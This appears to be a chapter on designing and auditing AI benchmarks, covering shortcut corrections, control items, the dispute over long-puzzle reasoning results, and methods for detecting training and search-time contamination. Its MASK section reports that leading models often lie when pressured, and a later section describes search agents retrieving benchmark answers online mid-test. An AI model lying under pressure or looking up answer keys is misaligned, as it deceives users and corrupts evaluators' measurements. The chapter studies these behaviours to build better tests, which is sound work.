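A partial-input test cannot detect a pattern that involves the part it withholds. In the first version of the tile generator, for example, a system that saw only the rules could score 100% on the chaining items. A system that saw only the questions would still score about 50%, so a test that withheld only the rules would miss the flaw. The designer should therefore run separate tests, one that withholds the rules and one that withholds the question.

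A third test could hide only the direction of each rule, so that "If a tile is red, it is square" becomes "Red and square are linked". The two matched tile items from the contrast set then become identical, so no system can get more than half of such items right on this test. If a model trains on part of the set, all items from the same list of rules should be in the same part. Otherwise the model may get credit for remembering the list.

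### Correcting a score for a shortcut

If the designer can't remove a shortcut, a simple correction gives a rough idea of its effect. Let $d$ be the share of items on which the target operation succeeds, and let $s$ be the chance that a shortcut gives the right answer when the operation fails. The observed accuracy is then

$$A = d + (1 - d)s.$$

Multiplying out gives $A = s + d(1 - s)$, so

$$d = \frac{A - s}{1 - s}.$$

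Suppose a system scores 80% on yes/no items, where guessing is right half the time. Then $d$ = (0.80 − 0.50) / (1 − 0.50) = 0.60. Out of 100 items, the system solves 60 by chaining rules and guesses on the other 40, getting 20 right.

The correction assumes that the system always answers correctly when the operation succeeds, which isn't true if it sometimes gets the format wrong or follows a shortcut instead of a correct deduction. Most importantly, $s$ applies only to the items on which the operation fails, while a partial-input baseline measures the shortcut on all items. If the shortcut works on 50% of all items but only 30% of those on which the operation fails, $d$ is 0.71. If it works on 70% of those items, $d$ is 0.33.

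The baseline $s$ should come from the system under test. Qwen2-7B's score after training isn't a suitable baseline for another system, because that system wasn't trained on the answers to the rest of the test. The correction also magnifies chance variation. With 400 items, a score of 80% has a standard error of two percentage points, and dividing by $1 - s = 0.50$ doubles it to four.

In MMMU-Pro, random choice scored 24.9% with the original options and 12.8% with the expanded set, in which some questions had fewer than ten options. Using the formula to correct GPT-4o's scores for random guessing gives 53% and 47%. The drop shrinks from 10.7 points to about six, so fewer lucky guesses explain less than half of the original drop. The rest may be because the extra options made it harder to eliminate wrong answers, or because some of them are defensible answers.

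### Control items and other ways to locate a failure

A *control item* removes the target operation from a test item but keeps its other demands. In the problem about Beth's cookies, the target operation is choosing the right calculations. A control item could keep the whole story and add the instruction "Multiply the batches by the dozens in each batch and by the number in a dozen, then divide by the number of people." The solver must still read the story, know what a dozen is, do the arithmetic and follow the answer format.

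Here are invented scores for three systems on a set of such problems:

| Version | System X | System Y | System Z |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original problem | 60% | 60% | 60% |
| Control item, with the calculation described | 97% | 62% | 61% |
| "A dozen is 12" added to the original | 61% | 95% | 60% |
| One retry if the program can't read the reply | 60% | 60% | 94% |

System X has trouble choosing the calculations, System Y lacks the definition of a dozen, and System Z gets the format wrong. Only System X's score is evidence about the target capability. A control for the tile items could keep the same ten rules and the yes or no answer, but change the question to whether the list contains a particular rule.

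Any extra sentence might change how a system reads the problem, so a designer who adds a fact should also test a version with a useless sentence of similar length, such as "A score is 20". A retry message should mention only that the program couldn't read the reply, because telling a system that its answer to a yes/no question was wrong reveals the right one.

An easier answer format can also help locate a failure. If a system fails to write the number of cookies but picks it correctly from four options, it may have trouble producing a readable answer. It may also have eliminated the other options, so the designer should correct for guessing before comparing the scores. If a system fails the format every time, supplying a missing fact can't raise its score, so the designer should fix the format first.

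Some systems have an ability but don't use it unless asked. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) considers models that answer questions about other people's beliefs correctly but don't act on those beliefs. The models may lack the ability, may not use it spontaneously, or may represent the beliefs without connecting them to their actions. Prompts that ask explicitly about another player's beliefs can improve a model's choices, which supports the explanation that the model has the ability but doesn't use it spontaneously. Whether such a prompt removes an extraneous demand depends on how the target capability is defined. If the capability includes noticing that beliefs matter, the prompt does part of what the model is being tested on.

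### Extra demands can penalise smaller models more

Psychologists face the same problem with children, who may fail a test of one ability because they misunderstand the question or forget part of it. Hu and Frank (2024) asked in *Auxiliary task demands mask the capabilities of smaller language models* whether such demands affect weaker language models more than stronger ones. They tested 13 open models with 1 billion to 70 billion parameters.

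Researchers tested a model's grammar with pairs of sentences such as "Rachelle had bought that chair" and "Rachelle had bought that chairs". In the harder test, they prompted the model to pick the more grammatical sentence. In the easier one, they only checked whether it gave the correct sentence a higher probability. They made a similar comparison for predicting the last word of a passage. For number-pattern analogies and trick questions with a tempting wrong answer, they compared having the model write the answer with having it choose between fixed options.

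Models generally scored higher on the easier tests, and the gap tended to be larger for smaller models. This link was statistically significant for analogies, grammar and word prediction, but not for the trick questions. The Pythia models were an exception, with a fairly constant gap on several tests. Hu and Frank also tested one model, OLMo 7B, at ten points in its training. On analogies and word prediction, the easier tests revealed its ability earlier.

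A comparison of small and large models can therefore exaggerate the difference in the target ability. But choosing between options isn't always easier than writing answers. Hu and Frank cite a 2024 study by West and colleagues in which models did better at writing them, perhaps because the wrong options were deliberately hard to reject. None of the 13 models Hu and Frank tested had been trained to follow instructions, which probably made questions about grammar unusually difficult for them.

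Later, much larger models follow instructions better, but GPT-5's trouble with the hard picture version of the box test suggests that extra demands still affect them. Developers of closed models often don't reveal the probabilities of whole answers, so evaluators may not be able to run the easiest test in Hu and Frank's study. They can still use control items and retries, which need only the model's replies.

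### The dispute over "The Illusion of Thinking"

In June 2025, researchers at Apple reported that the scores of leading models collapsed when puzzles became large enough. Critics replied that the tests had measured other things, including how much text a model would write. Shojaee, Mirzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Thinking*, used four puzzles, including these two:

- In the Tower of Hanoi, the solver moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, without ever putting a larger disk on a smaller one. With $n$ disks, this takes at least $2^n - 1$ moves.
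- In River Crossing, actors and their agents cross a river in a small boat. No actor may be with another actor's agent unless their own agent is there too.

The models had to write out every move, and a program checked each one. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and DeepSeek-R1 could use up to 64,000 tokens. Accuracy fell to almost zero when the puzzles passed a certain size, and near that point the models began to spend fewer tokens on thinking. In Tower of Hanoi and a puzzle with checkers, giving a model the solution method made little difference. Shojaee and colleagues suggested that current approaches might face fundamental barriers to general reasoning.

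Lawsen (2025) objected in *The Illusion of the Illusion of Thinking* that, at about ten tokens a move, the solution for 12 disks takes roughly 41,000 tokens and the solution for 13 would take 82,000, which is over the limit. He also noted that some models wrote that they would stop to keep the answer short. River Crossing has no solution for six or more pairs if the boat holds three people, so models had received zero for not solving these impossible puzzles. When Lawsen asked four models for a short program that would print the moves for 15 disks, their programs were usually right, although he ran only a few trials.

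Shojaee and colleagues accepted part of this and removed the puzzles with more than 12 disks and the River Crossing puzzles with six or more pairs. But the output limit doesn't explain the main result, because most models had collapsed before nine disks, as Lawsen noted. With eight disks, which take 255 moves, the first mistake typically came around move 40. River Crossing scores mostly collapsed at three pairs, which need only 11 moves. DeepSeek-R1 also failed when the researchers removed the randomness from its choice of words.

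Dellibarda Varela, Romero-Sorozabal and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking the Illusion of Thinking*, reran both puzzles with Gemini 2.5 Pro, making ten attempts at each size. They asked for only a few moves of the Tower of Hanoi at a time, then continued from the resulting position. The model still failed with about eight or more disks, so the length of a single reply wasn't the main obstacle.

In River Crossing, the model reliably solved puzzles with 100 pairs and a boat that holds four, but had much more trouble with five pairs and a boat that holds three. The larger boat makes the puzzle easier, so the number of pairs is a poor measure of difficulty. The result doesn't refute the original finding for small puzzles, because the rerun used a different model.

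Mistakes still accumulate when a model is asked for only a few moves at a time, since one wrong move can ruin the solution. Suppose a model gets each move right 99% of the time. It will complete 73% of five-disk puzzles, 28% of seven-disk puzzles, 8% of eight-disk puzzles and less than 1% of nine-disk puzzles. The drop looks sudden because each added disk roughly doubles the number of moves.

This calculation is too simple, because mistakes aren't independent. One model made its first mistake within 50 moves on 12 disks but got past 100 moves on ten. Raju and Netrapalli (2026), in *A Model of Errors in Transformers*, tried a different formula, in which small errors in a model's attention add up until they change its output. In a simple case of their formula, accuracy on a task of length $c$ is

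$$a = 1 - e^{-1/(rc^2)},$$

where $r$ measures the noise. If $r$ = 0.0001, accuracy is 98% at length 50, 63% at 100 and 22% at 200.

Raju and Netrapalli tested three models on eight tasks with about 200,000 prompts. For the Tower of Hanoi, they gave the models a method for finding each move and labelled the disks randomly so that a memorised solution wouldn't help. Accuracy still fell with length, much as the formula predicted. They conclude that accumulated random errors explain this drop better than a failure of reasoning does. However, a good fit doesn't prove what happens inside a model. The formula also failed for Gemini 2.5 Pro on ordinary addition until the prompt forced the model to use a fixed method.

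Critics also disagreed about what giving models the method had shown. The blogger Goedecke argued that models already know how to solve the Tower of Hanoi, so telling them again should make little difference. Shojaee and colleagues answered that the method didn't help with the less familiar checkers puzzle either. Both observations are consistent with models that know what to do but make mistakes while doing it.

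Later studies suggest that carrying out the steps is a large part of the difficulty. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (2025) describes a system built from language models that made no mistakes in solving the 20-disk puzzle, which takes more than a million moves. In *The Deterministic Horizon*, Yiu (2026) tested 12 models on keeping track of a sequence of changes. The models scored 76% to 94% with tools and 17% to 42% when they reasoned in text. In *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning* (2026), leading models without tools failed on deep logic circuits, even though every request finished. They did much better when they could run code.

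Shojaee and colleagues ruled out tools to test the models' own reasoning, much as a teacher might ask a student to integrate by hand. This is reasonable if the target is carrying out a long procedure without help. *Empirical Evidence of Complexity-Induced Limits in Large Language Models* (2026) defines reasoning as requiring every intermediate step to be valid, so a single slip counts as a reasoning failure. But if the target is finding a strategy, writing out the 255 correct moves for eight disks is mostly an extraneous demand. Even *A Knockout Blow for LLMs* in Communications of the ACM, which sided with Apple's researchers, concedes that many people make mistakes with eight disks.

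The original results are good evidence that these models were unreliable at long procedures, but weak evidence that they couldn't work out a strategy. A better design would test the two separately. It could test strategy by asking the model to write a program that solves the puzzle, and test single steps by asking for the next move from a random position. *LEAD* (2026) gives the model the strategy and asks for both a move and the resulting position, which distinguishes a wrong choice of move from a mistake in updating the position. Before running any of these tests, evaluators should use a program to confirm that each puzzle has a solution.

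### Separating dishonesty from error

A model that gives a false answer may be mistaken or lying. In *The MASK Benchmark*, Ren, Agarwal and colleagues (2025) separate the two by asking a model neutrally what it believes, then giving it a reason to say something else. They measure accuracy by comparing the model's belief with the truth, and honesty by comparing what it says under pressure with its belief.

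Suppose a model has to advertise trips to Australia's capital for a company that runs tours only in Sydney. (The capital is Canberra.) There are four possible combinations:

| Belief when asked neutrally | Statement in the advertisement | Accurate belief? | Honest? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canberra | Canberra | yes | yes |
| Canberra | Sydney | yes | no |
| Sydney | Sydney | no | yes |
| Sydney | Canberra | no | no |

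A test that checked only the advertisement would treat the two models that wrote "Canberra" alike, and would call an honest mistake a lie.

MASK contains more than 1,500 examples. According to *Depth-Wise Activation Steering for Honest Language Models* (2025), they include requests to invent statistics, continue a draft that contains falsehoods or repeat an earlier false statement. In one category, the prompt supplies the facts, so there is no need to ask about the model's beliefs. Ren and colleagues found that larger models were more accurate but not more honest. Most leading models did well on existing truthfulness tests but often lied under pressure. A truthfulness score could therefore rise as models learn more facts, even if they become no more honest.

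The neutral question is useful only if it reveals a stable belief. A model that answers "Canberra" half the time and "Sydney" the other half will sometimes appear to lie when its answers differ only by chance. A designer can ask the question several times in different words and set aside items whose answers vary. Some prompts may also look like requests for fiction, where a false statement isn't necessarily dishonest, so designers should check how a reasonable reader would understand them.

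### Choosing which demands to remove

Removing a demand can make a task less like its real use. If hospital software must save a diagnosis in a fixed format, a model that reasons well but breaks the format isn't ready to install. Allowing retries helps measure the model's diagnostic reasoning, but a test for deciding whether to install it should allow them only if the software does. The designer can report scores with and without retries and use the difference to estimate how much the format requirement lowers the score. Similarly, if a model will always have a code tool, the designer should include at least one test with the tool.

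The table lists common confounds, their usual effect on the score and a control for each.

| Confound | Usual effect | Control |
|---|---|---|
| Guessing between options | raises | Correct for chance, or score pairs with opposite answers |
| Cues in part of the item | raises | Withhold the other parts and test again |
| Patterns across the whole set | raises | Train a model on part of the set with key information withheld |
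| Remembering facts | raises, or lowers if the item contradicts them | Use invented or arbitrary content |
| Exposure to the test items | raises | Use new, private items |
| Preference for one answer | either | Score pairs with opposite answers |
| Outside tools | raises | Give every system the same tools, or none |
| Missing background fact | lowers | Supply the fact, and compare with a useless sentence |
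| Strict answer format | lowers | Allow a retry, and score the format separately |
| Long or difficult text | lowers | Use a control item with the same text |
| Many steps to write out | lowers | Ask for one step, or for a program |
| No valid solution, or a wrong key | lowers | Solve every item by program, or have two people solve it |
| Pressure to give a false answer | lowers | Ask the same question neutrally |

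## Preventing and detecting contamination

Paired items, control items and longer chains reveal little if a system already has the answers. Keeping the items private helps, but training data can also improve a system's results without containing the items themselves.

### Five kinds of exposure

| Kind of exposure | Example | Construction routes most at risk |
|---|---|---|
| Exact copy | The training data include Beth's problem and its answer | Reuse |
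| Paraphrase or translation | They include the same problem in other words, or in Chinese | Reuse, reform, and items drafted by a language model |
| Source material | They include the article that a question came from | Reuse, and items that experts write from published texts |
| Same type of item | They include thousands of other tile puzzles | All, especially items from a public generator |
| Answer found during the test | The system looks up the answer online | Reuse, and new items after publication |

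A reworked item can stay very close to the original. In *Rethinking Benchmark and Contamination for Language Models with Rephrased Samples*, Yang, Chiang and colleagues (2023) found a test problem and a training problem in GSM8K that differ in little but names and numbers. In the test problem, Emil is 19, and when he turns 24 he will be half his father's age and twice his brother's. In the training problem, Diane is 16, and when she turns 30 she will be half one person's age and twice another's. A system that has learnt to solve Diane's problem only has to put in new numbers to solve Emil's.

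Language models that draft test items may reproduce questions from their training data. CodeAlpaca, a set of 20,000 coding exercises that an OpenAI model generated, contains rephrased versions of 21 of the 164 problems in HumanEval, a well-known programming test.

Practice on the same type of item is the hardest kind of exposure to judge. A system that practised on thousands of tile puzzles may really have learnt to chain rules, but its score on more tile puzzles is weak evidence that it can chain them in a legal contract.

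### Keeping items out of training data

The designer can keep the items private, as a *held-out set*, and publish only a description and a few examples. But to test a system that runs on its developer's computers, the designer has to send the developer the questions. Zhang, Da and colleagues had this problem with GSM1k, Scale AI's private imitation of GSM8K (*A Careful Examination of Large Language Model Performance on Grade School Arithmetic*, 2024). They believed that developers don't usually train on questions received this way, but they kept back a few finished problems as a precaution.

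A designer can reduce the risk further by using accounts whose terms forbid training on the questions, recording which company received which items, and never sending the answer key. Asking a hosted model to draft or check items also sends them to its developer.

Keeping items private prevents outsiders from checking the answer keys. Zhang and colleagues promised to publish GSM1k when three open models of different lineages reached 95% on it, or in June 2025 at the latest. That date has passed, so newer models may have been trained on GSM1k.

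A *canary string* is a long random code that the designer puts in every file of a benchmark. Developers can remove any document containing the code from their training data, and outsiders can give a finished model the start of the code and ask it to complete the rest. A model that succeeds was almost certainly trained on text containing the code, though perhaps only on a page about canary strings. The code offers no protection if developers don't filter for it, or if someone posts a question on a forum without including the code.

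Another option is to use material newer than the system's training data. Such items lose their protection as soon as developers train the next model, and they may differ in difficulty from older ones. *Token Budget Saturation and Mechanistic Early Detection of Reasoning Non-Convergence* (2026) tested a model with training data up to July 2024 on AIME competition problems. The model solved 58.5% of the problems from 1983 to 2024 but only 36.7% of the 30 from February 2025.

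The paper mostly attributes that to difficulty, although it looks like memorisation. The model finished its reasoning on only 36.7% of the new problems, compared with 62.0% of the old ones, and it answered every new problem it finished correctly. It still answered 6.6% of the unfinished old problems correctly, perhaps from memory. It got none of the 19 unfinished new problems right, which the paper takes as a sign that memory no longer helped. But at a success rate of 6.6%, all 19 attempts would fail about 27% of the time anyway.

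Generating new test items with a program keeps exact copies out of a model's training data, but the model may still have been trained on other items from the same template. Zhang and colleagues note that programs that change only the numbers cover a tiny part of the possible problems.

### Searching the training data

Developers can search the training data directly for test items, and so can outsiders if the data are public. The simplest method flags an item if any run of, say, 13 consecutive words from it also appears in the training data. OpenAI used runs of 13 words for GPT-3 and 50 characters for GPT-4.

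Searching the training data for runs of words that also appear in the test set is fast, but it misses problems that have been slightly reworded. One GSM8K problem begins "Janet's ducks lay 16 eggs per day". Yang and colleagues had a language model rewrite the whole problem, starting with "Janet's ducks produce 16 eggs each day", and a search for ten-word runs missed the new version.

The method also raises false alarms. Two different algebra questions can have the same four options, such as "True, True" and "False, False". Two tile items that share only one rule can both contain the 12-word sequence "If a tile is red, it is square. If a tile is".

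An embedding search can find paraphrases. An *embedding* is a list of numbers that represents a text's meaning, and the usual measure of similarity between two embeddings $a$ and $b$ is the cosine of the angle between them:

$$\cos(a, b) = \frac{a \cdot b}{\lVert a \rVert \, \lVert b \rVert}$$

A cosine similarity of 1 means that two text embeddings point in the same direction, and a value near 0 usually means the texts are unrelated. Choosing a threshold is difficult. Yang and colleagues found that 0.8 might suit abstract algebra but would miss paraphrases in sociology, while 0.4 would raise many false alarms in algebra. They therefore used embedding search only to find the closest candidates, then asked GPT-4 whether any of them was the same question.

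They tested each method on 100 matching and 100 random pairs. These are the F1 scores for questions on American history:

| Method | Exact copies | Reworded | Translated into Chinese |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten-word overlap | 0.816 | 0 | 0 |
| English embeddings | 0.980 | 0.805 | 0 |
| Multilingual embeddings | 0.990 | 0.111 | 0.985 |
| Embedding search, then GPT-4 | 1 | 0.970 | 0.980 |

If the word-overlap method caught every exact copy, its score of 0.816 implies about 45 false alarms among the 100 random pairs.

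### How much paraphrases raise scores

Yang and colleagues trained Llama 2 13B on reworded test questions to see how much paraphrases could matter. Its score rose from 54.8% to 85.9% on MMLU and from 28.7% to 95.3% on GSM8K, both about the level of GPT-4 at the time. Training on Chinese translations of the MMLU questions raised its MMLU score to at least 80.9%. Training went through the questions 16 times, far more exposure than a model would normally get by accident.

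More recently, Spiesberger, Vazquez and colleagues (2026, *Soft Contamination Means Benchmarks Test Shallow Generalization*) searched the published training data of the language model Olmo 3 for duplicates of benchmark problems. They embedded 1% of the pretraining data and all the data from later stages, then had a language model judge the closest matches. They found at least one duplicate in content for every problem in MBPP, a set of short Python exercises, and for 75.9% of their problems from the competition site CodeForces.

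Standard filters would have missed most of these duplicates. The best single filter removed 6.5% of the CodeForces pairs, and all the filters together removed 10.9% for CodeForces and 0.6% for MBPP. *Silicon Bureaucracy and AI Test-Oriented Education* (2026) adds that fragments of solutions, discussions and text generated by other models can remain after developers delete exact copies.

Spiesberger and colleagues define a duplicate broadly, as a training example that teaches a system enough to solve the test item. One MBPP exercise is to write a function that flattens a nested list. Almost any large collection of code includes such a function, so a match doesn't mean that the test leaked.

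The CodeForces figure is also sensitive to false alarms, because one duplicate among hundreds of candidates is enough to count a problem as contaminated. If the judge wrongly accepted 1% of unrelated pairs as duplicates, 100 such pairs would produce at least one false match 63% of the time. In a hand-checked sample, the judge wrongly accepted up to 5.5%. A stronger model rechecked the flagged pairs, which should have removed many of the errors. The MBPP result is less sensitive to false alarms, since about 40% of the sampled candidates were duplicates.

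The researchers also tested whether exposure at a realistic rate affects scores. They trained three models on 10,000 ordinary examples, then repeated the training with 500 of these replaced by four reworked versions of each of 125 items from MuSR, a set of reasoning problems based on stories. Four versions per item matches their estimate for MBPP of four duplicates per 10,000 examples. After ten passes, the exposed models scored 9.9 to 11.4 points higher than the unexposed models on 125 other MuSR items. For Olmo 3, part of the gap arose because the unexposed model got worse during training.

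This result matters to anyone who publishes half of a set and keeps the other half private, because training on the public half can raise scores on the private half if both have the same design.

The effect varies between benchmarks. In a separate experiment, reworked versions of logic-grid puzzles barely helped Olmo 3. Reworked MBPP exercises raised its score on HumanEval from 55.3% to 67.0%, so the model may have learnt something about programming in general. Spiesberger and colleagues recommend reporting a related benchmark alongside the main one to distinguish narrow gains from broader ones. Their own comparison test for MuSR was too hard to make this distinction, because Olmo 3 scored 28% and guessing would give about 24%.

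### Testing a model without its training data

Most developers don't publish their training data, so outsiders have to look for signs of exposure in the model. If they can see the probabilities that the model assigns to text, they can check whether it finds the test items unusually predictable. Zhang and colleagues used the average log-probability per character:

$$\frac{1}{c} \sum_i \log p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$$

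Here $c$ is the number of characters, and $p(x_i \mid x_{<i})$ is the probability of each token given the ones before it. Values closer to zero mean more predictable text. A related test, Min-K% Prob, uses only the least predictable tokens, because a text that the model hasn't seen should contain a few tokens that the model gives low probability. On both tests, formulaic text can look like text the model has seen. Tile items, for example, repeat the same sentence so often that any model would soon predict them well.

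An order test uses the fact that a benchmark file lists its items in a particular order. A model that has never seen the file has no reason to find that order more probable than any other. The evaluator measures the probability of the whole list in its published order and in many random orders, then calculates

$$p = \frac{1 + \text{number of shuffles at least as probable as the published order}}{1 + \text{number of shuffles}}.$$

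If the model assigns the published order a higher probability than any of 99 shuffles, $p$ is 0.01. This is strong evidence of exposure unless the published order follows a pattern, such as easy items first. The test can miss a model that was trained on the items in a different order or one at a time.

Evaluators who can see only a model's replies can test for contamination by hiding part of an item and asking the model to fill it in. TS-Guessing, for example, hides a wrong option in a multiple-choice question. A model that restores an unusual option word for word has probably seen the question, but a match is weak evidence if the option is easy to guess, as in "10, 20, 30, __".

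| Method | Access needed | Typical false alarm | Typical miss |
|---|---|---|---|
| Word overlap | Training data | Standard phrases and options | Paraphrases and translations |
| Embedding search with a judge | Training data | Different questions on one topic | Duplicates outside the shortlist |
| Likelihood test | The model's probabilities | Formulaic text | Paraphrases |
| Order test | The model's probabilities | An order that follows a pattern | Shuffled or separate items |
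| Filling in a hidden part | Replies | Parts that are easy to guess | Paraphrases |
| Matched new set | Replies | New items that are harder | Models that can solve both sets anyway |

### GSM1k, a matched new set

The last method in the table compares a model's scores on the old items with its scores on new ones of the same kind and difficulty. GSM1k is the best-known example. For each GSM1k problem, a paid writer saw three GSM8K problems with the same number of steps and wrote a new one with that many steps. The writers couldn't use language models, paraphrase the examples or repeat a setting, and every answer had to be a positive whole number.

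Experienced reviewers checked each problem, and someone else solved it without seeing the answer. Of 2,108 problems, 1,419 passed this second solve and 1,375 passed a final audit. The answers to these problems tended to be slightly larger than those in GSM8K, so the researchers discarded some problems to match the distributions, leaving 1,205. The project cost about $180,000, or roughly $150 per finished problem.

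Zhang and colleagues tested the match in three ways:

- They showed people four GSM8K problems and one from GSM1k. People picked out the new problem 21.8% of the time, compared with 20% by chance.
- They gave 14 people 15 minutes to solve as many problems as they could. The average was 4.07 for GSM8K and 4.36 for GSM1k.
- They tested models released before GSM8K and found little difference between the two sets.

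These checks don't rule out a small difference in difficulty. The number of problems solved varied a lot from person to person, so GSM1k could be slightly harder or easier. GPT-2 XL, one of the older models, scored below 1% on both sets, so its results are almost no help in judging whether the two sets are equally difficult.

The table shows how many percentage points lower models scored on GSM1k than on GSM8K. A negative number means a model did better on the new problems. The standard prompt includes five worked examples from GSM8K, while the alternative prompt uses examples from elsewhere and a slightly different answer format.

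| Model family | Models tested | Gap with standard prompt | Gap with alternative prompt |
|---|---|---|---|
| Yi | 2 | 3.5 to 8.0 | 2.2 to 5.8 |
| Phi | 6 | 1.1 to 6.3 | −0.5 to 5.0 |
| Llama 3 | 4 | 1.1 to 6.2 | −3.4 to 2.3 |
| Mistral and Mixtral | 10 | −0.1 to 3.5 | −1.7 to 2.7 |
| GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 | 4 | −1.2 to 0.9 | −1.7 to −0.8 |
| Gemini | 4 | −3.8 to 0.6 | −1.4 to 3.5 |
| Claude | 4 | −2.2 to 0.9 | −2.4 to 0.6 |

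Zhang and colleagues conclude that some families, especially Phi and Mistral, were overfitted to GSM8K, while the leading models showed little sign of it. Even the overfitted models could solve new problems. Phi-2, for example, got just over half of GSM1k right.

The general pattern holds with both prompts, but results for individual models can change a lot. The gap for the smaller Llama 3 model fell from 5.4 points to 1.3. For DeepSeek's small maths model, the gap rose from −3.1 to 6.4 and the GSM8K score from 18.7% to 76.0%. That model's score with the standard prompt probably depended more on the answer format than on mathematics.

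With the standard prompt, Phi-2 scored 56.6% on GSM8K and the much larger Llama 2 70B scored 55.2%. On GSM1k, Phi-2 lost 6.3 points and Llama 2 lost only 0.8. Models of similar ability should lose about the same amount if GSM1k is simply harder, so this difference suggests that something else affected Phi-2. It might still be a feature of the new problems, such as longer sentences, that lowers Phi-2's score more than Llama 2's.

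*Excess Separability* (2026) points out that a gap between a model's scores on GSM8K and on a matched set can come from memorisation, a kind of difficulty the sets weren't matched on, or the model's adjustment to GSM8K's style, and that scores alone can't distinguish these causes. It proposes training a simple classifier to tell the two sets apart by surface features. If the classifier does no better than chance, the sets match on those features. If it does much better, the features it relies on show where the matching failed.

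Zhang and colleagues also found that models which assigned higher probabilities to GSM8K's test problems tended to have larger gaps, as we would expect if they had memorised some of the problems. But Math-Shepherd, a version of Mistral 7B, had one of the largest gaps (7.2 points) although it assigned the problems relatively low probabilities. It had learnt from a second model that scored steps of reasoning, and that model may have passed on information about the solutions. The Llemma models assigned the problems high probabilities but had almost no gap. Developers can also overfit a model without training on the test, for instance by choosing the version that scores best on it.

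The published GSM1k results stop in July 2024, when the best models already scored over 95% on GSM8K, according to their developers. At that level, a matched set of new problems is little help in detecting contamination in newer models, because a model that memorised every old problem may solve the new ones too and score equally well on both.

### Whether rewriting restores a contaminated set

Writing a new set is expensive, so many researchers rewrite the old items instead. *The Emperor's New Clothes in Benchmarking?* (Sun, Wang and colleagues, 2025) tested 20 rewriting methods against two criteria. *Fidelity* is the share of items on which an uncontaminated model gets the same result, right or wrong, before and after the rewrite. *Contamination resistance* is the share of rewritten items on which the model gets the same result before and after training on the originals.

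Here is an invented example with five items:

| Model and version | Item 1 | Item 2 | Item 3 | Item 4 | Item 5 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Clean model, original items | right | right | wrong | wrong | wrong |
| Clean model, rewritten items | right | wrong | wrong | wrong | right |
| Contaminated model, rewritten items | right | right | wrong | right | right |

The clean model's average score is 40% on both versions, but its results match on only three of the five items, which gives a fidelity of 0.6. Resistance is also 0.6, because contamination changed the results on items 2 and 4.

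Sun and colleagues started with 14 models and kept the ten that passed a likelihood test, an order test and a guessing test on all five benchmarks. These tests can miss paraphrases, so some of the ten may have already seen paraphrased test items. They then contaminated the models on purpose. In the mild version, they trained a model for one pass on the test items mixed with 20,000 ordinary examples. In the intensive version, they trained it for three passes on the test items alone.

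These are some of the average results for MMLU after mild contamination:

| Change to the items | Fidelity | Resistance |
|---|---|---|
| None | 1.000 | 0.882 |
| Spelling mistakes | 0.927 | 0.883 |
| Synonyms | 0.935 | 0.888 |
| Translation into Chinese | 0.761 | 0.880 |
| Six changes combined | 0.686 | 0.901 |
| New questions about related facts | 0.655 | 0.971 |

None of the 16 rewriting methods meant to preserve an item's meaning made items significantly more resistant to contamination on all five benchmarks. Four methods that used a language model to write new questions from the old ones significantly increased resistance on the two benchmarks where the researchers tried them, but their fidelity was low. No method did well on both resistance and fidelity overall.

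Some rewrites also made the original answer wrong. For example, one turned a question about the voting age into a question about the United States.

Both measures need a baseline. If a model scores 70% on two unrelated sets, its results will match on 58% of randomly paired items (0.7² + 0.3²), so a fidelity of 0.655 is quite low. Resistance would rarely reach 1 even without memorisation, because any further training changes some answers. Training a model on unrelated items would show how many answers change for this reason.

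Low fidelity also matters less when building a single-capability set than when trying to preserve MMLU. The whale item *should* give different results once systems can no longer answer it from memory. But the study is good evidence against relying on synonyms or translation to make memorised items usable again.

### Answers found during the test

A system that can search the web may find a benchmark's answers even if it never saw them in training. Han, Mankikar and colleagues (2025) named this problem in *Search-Time Data Contamination*, after testing search agents on three benchmarks. For about 3% of the questions, the agents found the dataset with its answers on Hugging Face, a site for sharing models and data. When the researchers blocked the site, the agents' accuracy on those questions fell.

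Wang, Zhang and colleagues (2026), in *Search-Time Contamination in Deep Research Agents*, distinguish three levels, each with its own method of detection:

- The agent's search results include a benchmark's page or a site that hosts exam questions. A program looks for known patterns in the web addresses.
- The agent opens a page that contains the question or its source but not the answer. A program measures the longest run of text that the page and the question share.
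- The agent opens a page that contains the question and its answer. A language model checks for this.

In one study, an agent called Tongyi Deep Research answered six sets of medical questions. It found pages that explicitly gave the answer for 0.9% of the questions in MedXpertQA, a recent set, and 24% in the older MedMCQA. In MedMCQA, the agent's current answer was right 19% of the time just before it found such a page and 79% just after. The two milder levels of contamination didn't consistently help.

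Wang and colleagues estimate that contamination raised scores by up to four points. That figure appears to come from an agent's results on 149 questions in Humanity's Last Exam, a set of very hard expert questions. The agent scored 24.8% overall and 20.8% on the questions with no sign of contamination. But it found explicit answers to only three of the 149, which could have added at most two points. The rest of the difference may be because some questions led the agent to search more widely than others.

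Finding answers online may barely change a model's score. Google's Gemini Deep Research opened pages containing both the question and its answer for 60 of 100 questions from another medical set. It scored 99% with web search and 97% without, so it could already answer most of them.

Blocking known sites only partly helps, because copies turn up elsewhere. Valyu, an agent that seems to search curated sources such as the medical database PubMed, found no answers to the same 100 questions. When the questions came from PubMed articles, it found 78% of the answers. Wang and colleagues recommend giving every agent the same closed collection of documents, recording every search and page, and requiring registration to download benchmarks. Changes to the web and to search engines can also make the same questions easier or harder over time, which is another reason to use a fixed collection (Chen, 2026).

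Test runs can make contamination worse. *Emergent stigmergic coordination in AI agents* suggests that agents leave traces on the web that later agents can find, so exposure may grow with each run.

Fresh questions also help detect contamination. The Decoder's *AI search agents often confirm what they already know* describes a comparison between BrowseComp, a set of hard-to-find facts, and LiveBrowseComp, which uses recent ones. Three newer models, Kimi K2.6, MiniMax M2.5 and GLM 5.1, often solved the older questions in a few searches, as if confirming an answer from memory. They needed many more searches for the recent questions, though recent facts may also be harder to research.

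### What to do with a suspect item

The right response depends on how strong the evidence is and whether the designer can write an equivalent item.

| Evidence | Response |
|---|---|
| The training data contain the item or a close paraphrase with its answer, or a log shows that a system found the answer | Replace the item, or drop it if no equivalent is available |
| The evidence is indirect, such as a high likelihood, a source article in the training data or a page with the question but no answer | Keep the item, but report it separately |
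| The system has practised on the same type of item | Keep the item, and report a second score on a different type |

If any system has seen an item, the designer should replace or drop it for every system, so that all are tested on the same items. A replacement should have the same demands and difficulty. Dropping suspect items without replacing them can make a set harder, since Spiesberger and colleagues found that easier CodeForces problems were more likely to have duplicates.

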